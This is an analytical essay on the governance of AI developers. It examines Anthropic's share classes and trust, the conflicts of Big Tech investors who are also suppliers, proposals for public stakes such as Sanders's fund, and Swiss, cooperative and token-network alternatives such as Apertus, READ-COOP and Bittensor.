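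Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have divided control between themselves and a separate group of trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
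| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only to elect and remove most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |

Each founder has one vote in the Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its 50.1% of the votes. The founders' own Class A holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and stock awards, which is at most about 13% of the shares outstanding after the offering. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' votes don't depend on their economic stake and that new shares won't dilute those votes, so the founders could sell most of these shares and keep their majority.

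Anthropic's founders can win ordinary shareholder votes, possibly including one on a merger, but they can't choose most of the board. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. It is meant to have five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. If they decide by simple majority, three of them can replace most of the board. Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power, not the founders', according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

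The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They can only change the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to find four people willing to vote against Amodei, put them on the board, and hope that the staff accepted his dismissal. OpenAI's board, which had the power to dismiss its chief executive directly, failed when it tried.

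A vacancy can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the listing, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the board had split evenly, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. So the trustees could have lost their majority by being slow to fill a seat, without anyone taking away their rights.

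Critics have worried more about whether shareholders can abolish the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the Trust's details were unpublished and that stockholders could apparently overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) confirms that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and calls this a failsafe. The required majority grows over time.

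Whitehead concluded in May 2026 that the founders, Amazon and Google therefore had ultimate authority. The listing has made that less likely, because Amazon and Google now hold non-voting shares. If the failsafe still exists, counts Class F votes and requires 75%, other shareholders could not abolish the Trust without the founders, and the founders would need about half of the remaining votes to do so. This protects the Trust fairly well against either group acting alone, but it protects the public less well if both groups want to release a product that the trustees oppose.

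The trustees are also less independent than their title suggests. They elect their own successors, but they serve one-year terms. According to Whitehead, they must also consult the chief executive about appointments. Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. She can't overrule the Trust there, but she may influence whom it considers.

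Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. If the Trust's share were also gone, a hostile buyer would still have to win two annual elections to replace most of a seven-member board. That delay would help protect the company from someone who wanted its models for a bad purpose, but shareholders would need just as long to remove bad directors.

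### Who can enforce a mission

All these arrangements are meant to serve some public purpose as well as profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their different legal structures affect what they do. She argues that all three end up favouring financial interest when it conflicts with public purpose, because training and running AI costs so much that they have to keep raising money.

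"Any tension" is too strong. Anthropic says that it finished an early version of its model Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition, so OpenAI launched ChatGPT first. But Anthropic was then a small company with few customers to disappoint. If Lévesque's explanation is right, such restraint will become rarer as the sums grow, so a single early example is only weak evidence against it.

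Outsiders have little legal power to hold AI companies to their stated purposes. Google's promise to benefit humanity is only a statement of aims, and Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation, so nobody can sue it merely for breaking that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with their purposes written into their charters, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors of such a corporation for failing to balance profit with its purpose. Someone harmed by the company's AI can't bring that claim, though they might have another.

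Going public makes such a lawsuit much easier to bring. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% would have been worth about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought roughly 24,000 shares. A charity or a few rich critics could therefore qualify. They would probably lose, since a court will accept almost any decision that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably have made. Directors could rely on that rule whether they rushed a release or delayed it.

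Because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, attorneys general also supervise the company and can take the nonprofit to court for neglecting its purpose. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. A committee of the Foundation can also stop a model's release. These are the most specific powers in any of the structures, but they depend on an elected official willing to confront one of the richest companies in the country and on a committee that OpenAI's own Foundation appoints.

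Private lawsuits are a poor substitute. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in a case that could have changed its leadership. Weeks of the trial dealt with whether the people who run OpenAI deserve trust, but Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the result did not settle that question. Eadicicco and Duffy report that his lawyer planned to appeal.

### Investors who are also suppliers

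Large technology companies own much of OpenAI and Anthropic, sell them computing power and compete with them. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimated most of the stakes below in March 2026. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

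| Investor | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic | What it sells to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23% | About 1% | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | Up to 6%, if it completes its investment | 14.6% | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Google | – | 13.4% | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Nvidia | About 4% | About 3% | Chips |

The Japanese investor SoftBank holds about another 13% of OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia bought more of Anthropic in November 2026, when a group of technology companies invested $26 billion alongside the public offering. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic much higher, to 23.6%, if it converted them all, but it has chosen not to waive a limit on conversion.

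Much of the money returns to the investors as orders for computing. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Google has put in about $33 billion, including its part of the November placement, and will receive at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic by July 2033. Anthropic owes both sums whether or not it uses the computing. In an earlier deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

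Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but the two companies can influence it in other ways. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. Cloud providers also sell Claude to their customers for a fee. According to Lichtenberg, roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compared with 11% in 2023. These sales also showed the three companies Anthropic's prices and terms. A supplier could influence a developer without a seat on its board if it could both delay the developer's next training run and stop recommending its products to customers.

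Suppliers' stakes in Anthropic also give them a reason to treat it well. Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price, so Amazon would lose about $80 billion if it did something that halved Anthropic's value. Anthropic has also spread its purchases across several suppliers. A funding announcement on the website of the Singaporean investment fund GIC lists agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, whose xAI is a direct competitor. OpenAI relied far more heavily on Microsoft in 2023, but has since renegotiated that partnership so that it can work with Amazon and Google.

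But what protects Anthropic may be bad for its customers. Suppose Google loses a sale that would have earned it $100 in profit, and Anthropic earns the $100 instead. Google's stake gives it a claim to $13.40 of that profit, so it has slightly less reason to cut its price to win the sale. The effect is small for one investor and one sale, but several of the largest AI companies now profit when their rivals do. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that such conflicts are hard to foresee or mitigate.

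### A few firms on every layer

Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises a bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The bulletin divides the supply of AI into five layers: chips and other hardware, data centres and cloud services, data, models, and the applications people use. Only a couple of companies are present in all five.

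The large American firms typically worked on a couple of these layers in 2000, and in recent years have worked on three or more. They have expanded by buying and investing in companies as well as by building things themselves. They account for a dominant share of the deals in model development. The seven most valuable of the top 20 AI firms are all American and together are worth more than twice as much as the other 13 combined.

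A company can also have power without being on many layers. TSMC makes advanced chips for much of the industry, and ASML makes equipment that chip factories need. The BIS economists describe both as chokepoints, although neither covers much of the rest of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, build some of the best models but do not control chips, data centres or cloud platforms. They have tried to make up for this with long contracts for computing power.

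Google DeepMind's position is unusual because, as part of Alphabet, it can use Google's own chips and data centres and offer its models through Google's search engine and phones. No outside cloud supplier could threaten to cut it off, as one might threaten Anthropic. That makes it more secure as a business, but it also removes a party that could refuse to help if Alphabet's leaders wanted to misuse a model. Google still depends on outside chip factories, but a factory can't easily stop a customer from using chips it has already delivered.

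### Protection from shareholders

Whitehead takes seriously the argument that concentrated votes protect founders from impatient shareholders. She notes that most of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had formally met the standard criteria for good governance. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. On the day the company went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A chief executive whom shareholders could easily replace would find it harder to keep that promise.

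Meta's record is evidence against trusting founders who are insulated from shareholders. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised the safety of children on its platforms at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child safety claims, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts. If Zuckerberg still owned about 13% of Meta, he would bear roughly $2.4 billion of the cost, and other shareholders, who could not have outvoted him, would bear the rest. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that controllers with small stakes escape most of the cost of their mistakes. It doesn't prove that an ordinary company would have behaved better, since shareholders without a controlling founder might also have put profits ahead of the warnings.

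Pension funds and other institutions have asked for time limits on founders' extra votes. A limit would make it possible to remove a founder who had become reckless, but it would give the votes to investors who mostly want a return. Anthropic's arrangement is more promising, because the trustees don't profit from a release and can change most of the board while the founders are still there. But it is untested, so nobody knows whether the trustees would use their power against founders whom the staff admire.

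Founders still need money to pay suppliers, even if they are protected from their shareholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The offering and the private placement added about $105 billion, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion. Operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so at that rate Anthropic could cover its costs for more than three years with no revenue. Delaying one model would cost far less than losing all revenue, so Amodei can afford to keep his promise for a while.

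Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly four times what it has in hand. It can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing or investors provide more money. If a long pause used up its cash, it would have to ask suppliers such as Amazon and Google to release it from its contracts, and they could set conditions that their non-voting shares do not let them impose.

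## Observation: states, public funds and cooperatives

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that earn money but carry no votes. Most proposals for giving the public a stake in AI would put citizens in a similar position, with a much smaller share. A few would also let a public body vote on what developers do. Income can compensate people who lose work to AI, but the public would need some decision-making power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

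### Small stakes

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The proposal offered citizens returns but no vote over any developer.

OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake, according to reports covered in July 2026 in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Sam Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If a fund paid out a twentieth of that every year, each American would get about $6 a year.

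President Trump told TIME magazine on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading developers, but when the interviewers asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

India may do something similar on a smaller scale. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, because of the public support it has received. Kalash thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake. A state that pays for a developer's computing could start to expect part of the company in return.

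In August 2025 the American government converted $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid support for the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of the company. Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the public's shares strengthen the existing directors. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the stake's value at $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after a sell-off. The Intel deal is one of 43 such deals in Trump's second term. Some rest on untested legal authority, and nobody in Washington manages them as a single portfolio.

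The size of an ownership stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which gives it no profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. Within months, the administration threatened a veto to keep a plant in Illinois operating. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes one of China's most popular chatbots. That stake let the state-backed company appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

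The table puts the main arrangements roughly in order of how much say they would give the public.

| Arrangement | Share of the income | Say in decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Returns for every citizen, amount unspecified | None offered | Proposed in April 2026 |
| Indian stake in Sarvam AI | Small | Unclear | Reported as a possibility in July 2026 |
| American stake in OpenAI | 5% | Unclear | Reported in July 2026; Trump undecided in September |
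| American stake in Intel | 9.9% | No board seat, and votes that mostly follow the board | Agreed in August 2025 |
| Senator Sanders's fund | 50% | Half of the votes in every class of shares, and board seats | Sent to a Senate committee in June 2026 |

### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to have both the income and the votes that come with shares in large AI companies. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax these companies once, at 50%, and make them pay in shares. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or very large models. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI part.

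American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new shares for the fund, which would then own half of the 200, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. Whenever the company later sold new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, sells new shares for $10 billion. The fund's holding rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Raising money would become much more expensive for developers that depend on outside investment, and they would probably grow more slowly. Some of the bill's supporters may see that as an advantage.

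The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including those with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would keep 30%. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through a special share. Read literally, this rule would require a second copy of that share for the fund, so the Trust and the fund could each block the other's candidates.

Half of the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, and it would usually be enough to pass one too, because some private shareholders never vote. In his op-ed on the plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill goes further by requiring the fund to take as many seats as its shares entitle it to. Many American companies fill each board seat with the candidate who gets the most votes, so the fund could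 perhaps choose their whole boards.

Seven commissioners would cast these votes. The president would nominate four from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from a list drawn up by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, none could own shares in the companies, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection against removal may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

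If the commission decides by simple majority, four people could direct half of the votes at every large American AI company, from the chipmakers to the model developers. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, objects that fewer than a dozen "oligarchs" now decide AI's future. The commissioners would be much more accountable to the public than those executives are, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. But there would be fewer of them, all acting through one body. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could fill four of the seats with its own people as terms expired.

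American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries that one shareholder in every boardroom would lead competitors to coordinate. It overstates the law when it says that owning shares in competing companies is generally illegal, since index funds routinely do this. American law does forbid the same person to be a director of two competitors, and commissioners who appoint directors at both would come close to breaking that rule. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating how competitors compete, but this could also hinder safety measures. If every developer had a dangerous model nearly ready, the commission might want to vote for a pause at all of them, and the companies could argue that the bill forbids it.

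The income is also less certain than it looks. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American. But according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends. Dividends go to all holders of the same shares, so the fund would get $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. Sanders acknowledges that many of them make no profit. In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), he said the public would not lose money even if AI shares crashed. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose that income.

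The bill is unlikely to pass for now. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when Sanders introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

Opinion polls about AI in general can't show whether Americans would support this proposal. Stan reports that TIME's interviewers cited polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres, but someone might oppose a data centre near their home and still want shares in the company that runs it. A useful poll would ask about the payment and the votes separately, because a person could welcome $1,000 a year but not want seven political appointees to choose the directors.

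### What Alaskans and Norwegians get

Supporters of public AI funds usually point to Alaska and Norway, which both invest oil money for the public.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. The findings in Sanders's bill list recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Residents do not vote the fund's shares. A state corporation runs the fund under six trustees appointed by the governor, and the corporation and the investment managers it hires vote the shares.

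These swings are partly political. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve each payment. Politicians now argue every year about how to split the money between dividends and public services. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) puts the fund at $86 billion. Withdrawing 5% of that yields about $4.3 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents takes less than a fifth of it. The rest pays for public services, which also benefit residents, but residents have no way to insist on a dividend.

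In December 2021 the trustees dismissed the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell, after strong investment returns. She called it political retribution for opposing the larger withdrawals the governor wanted. The trustees denied this.

Norway's fund helps pay for the national budget instead of sending citizens cheques, and the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value in an average year. A branch of the central bank manages the fund, votes its shares and publishes most of its votes before shareholder meetings. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company, so it can rarely decide a vote alone. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than 75% of the votes.

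Reason argues that Norway has struggled to keep the fund out of politics because politicians and the public quarrel over which companies are ethical enough to own. The fund's ethical rules let the central bank exclude companies that contribute to serious abuses, and in 2025 the government feared that these rules might force the fund to sell its small stakes in large technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Partly to avoid such sales, parliament suspended new exclusions that November while a commission reviewed the rules.

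Alaska's and Norway's funds are good evidence that a public fund can grow for decades and remain fairly honest. But neither has ever held half of a company, so they aren't evidence of how a fund would behave if it could choose Nvidia's directors.

### When the regulator owns shares

Norway's decision illustrates the conflict that worries Kalash most. A state that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to investigate it, make it pay for harm or break it up. Steven Boykey Sidley raises the same objection in a column for Daily Maverick, a South African news site, although he finds the case for public stakes of 5% to 10% stronger than he expected.

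Citizens would have the conflict too if they received dividends. Suppose Sanders's fund is worth $7 trillion, and a strict new safety law would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. If the fund paid out 5% a year, every American would lose about $100 a year. That isn't much compared with the harm from a serious accident, but people would notice the smaller payment immediately and might never know which accident the law had prevented.

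The American government already has a large financial interest in AI companies, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. It also takes a share of the proceeds from some Nvidia chip sales to China. A 5% stake without votes would add fairly little to this interest, though a 50% stake would add a great deal. Taxes can also pay for the same benefits as a stake without anyone having to decide how to vote the shares. Roll Call reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a universal basic income with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, though he also mentioned giving everyone an investment account.

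The other danger is that a government uses its shares to control people. A ministry that chose half of a developer's directors could press the company to let police search users' conversations, or to train its models not to criticise the government. A private developer can refuse and go to court. Reason points to Russia, where Vladimir Putin has drained the national wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and to Saudi Arabia, whose fund Human Rights Watch has linked to abuses. It considers anything so extreme unlikely in America.

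Kalash proposes making public ownership passive. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would hold the shares, with limited voting rights or none. The fund would either take no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. Rules on safety and content would come from ordinary laws, which independent regulators and courts would enforce equally against every company.

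This would make it much harder for a president to use public shares to change what a model tells people. It would do less to protect regulators' independence, because even a fund without votes loses money when a regulator delays a product. It would also give up what Sanders wants most, the public's ability to "stand up and say no", because trustees with a purely financial mandate would have little reason to oppose a dangerous release that was likely to make money. The choice is therefore between passive shares, which spread the income but leave control with the current founders and boards, and voting shares, which move some of that control to whoever appoints the people who vote.

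A narrower arrangement could give a public fund non-voting shares and a separate safety body a veto over releases that fail published tests. The golden share in US Steel shows that a government will use a veto, but may do so to please voters in a particular town, so the law would have to define the grounds for a veto tightly.

Passive shares also don't prevent other kinds of political pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal relationship that had raised security concerns. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump contacted it and senior officials assured it that Huang's return posed no security risk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time, but it could still influence who ran the company because Nvidia needs its permission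 to sell advanced chips abroad.

Trump has since talked about taking a stake in Nvidia as well. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that it is unclear how this would work, because Nvidia has not received grants like those the government turned into Intel shares. Primack (2026) writes in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that a stake would not be free-market capitalism, but "that ship has long since sailed". If the government can already help decide who runs Nvidia, a formal stake with published limits on its votes might make its influence easier to see.

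### A model that belongs to nobody's shareholders

A state can also build a model and give it away. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

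Apertus gives the Swiss public neither dividends nor votes, and the institutions that made it decide what goes into the next version. But anyone, anywhere, can use, inspect and change the current version, and no future government can withdraw it. Shareholders don't normally get these rights. Owning shares in OpenAI, for example, wouldn't let a citizen check what its models were trained on, as a Swiss journalist can with Apertus.

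The smaller version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. The larger one needs about 35 gigabytes.

Switzerland's Apertus models took far less computing power to train than the leading commercial models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The larger Apertus model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sanders's bill would tax a model's developer only if training took at least 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall below the threshold.

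A publicly owned model can still depend on technology the public doesn't control. The supercomputer that trained Apertus belongs to the Swiss public but runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia can't switch off the machine or change the finished model, but an American export ban could prevent Switzerland from buying the chips for a much larger successor. The Swiss parliament could also cut funding for a successor to save money.

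### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

A group of users, rather than a state, can also own an AI service. READ-COOP, a European cooperative society based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, a platform that turns handwritten historical documents into searchable text. For example, a historian can upload scanned letters for a model to transcribe. If the handwriting is unusual, she can correct some pages and train her own model on them.

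The platform grew out of a research project that received about €8 million from the European Union between 2016 and 2019. Shortly before the grant ended, the project's partners founded the cooperative to keep the service alive. It now has more than 200 members, mainly archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers. Members buy shares to join, but users cover most of the running costs by paying for transcription beyond a free allowance. The cooperative reinvests its surplus in the platform. Public money paid for the riskiest stage, before the members took over a working platform.

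European law normally gives each member of such a society one vote, however many shares they own. So a national archive that has invested heavily has no more votes than a retired historian with the minimum holding. Unlike in an ordinary company, nobody can gain control by buying shares, though someone could still recruit friendly members before an important vote.

Most people who use Transkribus are not members. Far more than 100,000 people have registered, and nearly all of them are what Schlager and Ostrom call authorised users, who can have documents transcribed but cannot help set prices or choose which models to develop. They can become members if they want a say in those decisions. Members want much the same thing as each other, which on Hansmann's account makes it fairly easy for them to decide together.

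Computing is less of an obstacle for READ-COOP than for a cooperative building a general chatbot, because a model that only reads handwriting can be small enough to train and run on a modest number of processors. The cooperative has to buy those processors from companies it does not control, but it does not need a ten-year contract with a cloud provider that also competes with it. If its members wanted a general model as good as the best commercial ones, they would need billions of euros, and would probably end up renting a supplier's model and owning only the service built on top.

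A larger cooperative would also have trouble getting its members to vote. In a cooperative of a million people where 2% take part, 10,001 votes are a majority, and the managers can probably organise that many. Like small shareholders, members have little reason to study the accounts. Britain's Co-operative Group, which had millions of members, discovered in 2013 that its bank was short of £1.5 billion in capital. A review by the former minister Paul Myners found that the group's elected directors had lacked the expertise to supervise the managers.

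The directors of an AI cooperative would face a harder version of this problem, because a model can have flaws that even its engineers don't understand. READ-COOP's members can check their model more easily than most, because an archivist can see whether it has misread a letter by looking at the original.

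## Observation: token networks and jointly trained models

READ-COOP gives each member one vote, so nobody can buy control of it, whereas token networks usually tie influence to tokens that anyone can buy. Bittensor, the best-known token network for AI, fails the test of distributed ownership because a single foundation holds the three keys that control its software, although supporters of token networks expect open participation to keep control dispersed.

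*A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (Kersic and Turkanovic, 2024) distinguishes distributed AI, where many machines share the work but one organisation owns or coordinates them, from decentralised AI, which has no central control and no single point of failure. A company that trains a model in ten data centres on four continents has distributed but not decentralised AI, because the company still makes all the decisions.

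### How a token network shares out rights

A token is an entry in a ledger that many computers maintain together. Its holder can sell it, and the network's software may give the holder a vote or an income. To receive either, holders often have to stake their tokens, which means locking them up in support of themselves or another participant. The more tokens are staked in support of a participant, the more that participant's judgement counts.

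*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, cost about $345 in March 2026, and that all of them together were worth $3.4 billion. The network had 128 subnets, each with its own task, such as generating text or working on protein folding, and each with room for 256 participants. "Miners" run the AI models and "validators" score their work. The software creates new tokens and gives 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. People who do neither job can stake their tokens behind a validator for a share of its earnings.

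To combine the scores, the software caps each miner's scores at the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. Suppose one validator has 60% of the stake and gives a miner 0.2 out of 1, while two others, with 20% each, give 0.9. Both high scores become 0.2. This stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a friend's pay. But if the large validator gives its own friend 0.9 and the others give 0.2, its 0.9 stands because it holds more than half of the stake.

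### Who has the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed records of 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) on the 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and the best-paid 1% received 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held at least 51% of the stake.

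The percentages are based on wallet counts that seem to include many past participants, since some subnets in the study had more than 10,000 wallets but a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time. Over time, it typically took about 1% to 2% of wallets to form a majority, which would be three to five wallets on a full subnet.

The Herfindahl index suggests less concentration. Its median was 886 on the 10,000-point scale, about what eleven equal holders would score and low enough for American agencies to call a market unconcentrated. The Gini coefficient for the same stake was 0.98. Both figures can be right because a dozen large holders can have similar amounts while thousands of others have almost nothing.

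Rewards were more strongly correlated with stake than with quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was roughly 0.80 to 0.95, while for miners, the correlation between reward and the score for trustworthy work was 0.10 to 0.30. Some of the correlation between stake and reward may arise because people can stake what they earn.

Lui and Sun suggest ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. A large holder could avoid this limit by splitting its tokens among several wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI platform. Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values subnets.

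More recent holdings are public. The table uses the stakes that taostats' *Subnet Metagraph* listed for one subnet in April 2026. A validator's weight is its stake in the subnet's own token plus 18% of the TAO staked behind it on Bittensor's central "root" network.

| Holder | Weight from TAO | Weight from subnet tokens | Total | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 249,350 | 406,486 | 655,836 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
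| Second | 189,110 | 278,486 | 467,596 | 16.9% | 40.7% |
| Third | 8,161 | 400,078 | 408,239 | 14.8% | 55.5% |
| Fourth | 33,170 | 243,982 | 277,152 | 10.0% | 65.5% |
| All others | – | – | about 951,000 | 34.5% | 100% |

The two largest validators together hold less than half the stake and the three largest hold more than half, so the smallest coalition that can decide scores is three of the 256 participants. One of the others, with 236,417, looks inactive, but excluding it still leaves the number at three. The number could be lower if one person runs two of the validators. On a different subnet in June, taostats' *Subnet Metagraph* showed a single validator with about 86% of the stake, enough to decide every miner's score alone.

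Some of a validator's stake belongs to people who can move it elsewhere if the validator behaves badly. This is a better safeguard than most small shareholders have, though these backers have the same weak incentive to pay attention. In Lui and Sun's data, concentration also fell as subnets grew and aged, but it levelled off after about six months at an index of around 800, equivalent to stake split equally among twelve or thirteen holders.

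### Three keys above the subnets

Holders of a majority of the stake on a subnet decide who gets paid there, but they can't change Bittensor's software. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that upgrades go through a "Triumvirate" of three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that token holders have no vote on upgrades, so buying even half of all TAO would give someone no formal say in the rules.

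Token holders used to have slightly more say, through a senate that no longer exists. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes how foundation employees made proposals, which the senate, made up of the validators with the most backing, had to approve by majority.

According to Bittensor's developer documentation, the foundation is keeping control to protect the project and make sure it works while it hands over power in careful steps. That is sensible for a young network, where somebody has to repair serious faults quickly. But it is hard to reconcile with the Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, which claims that openness and decentralisation are "immutably written" into the network's code, because anyone who can replace the code can remove both.

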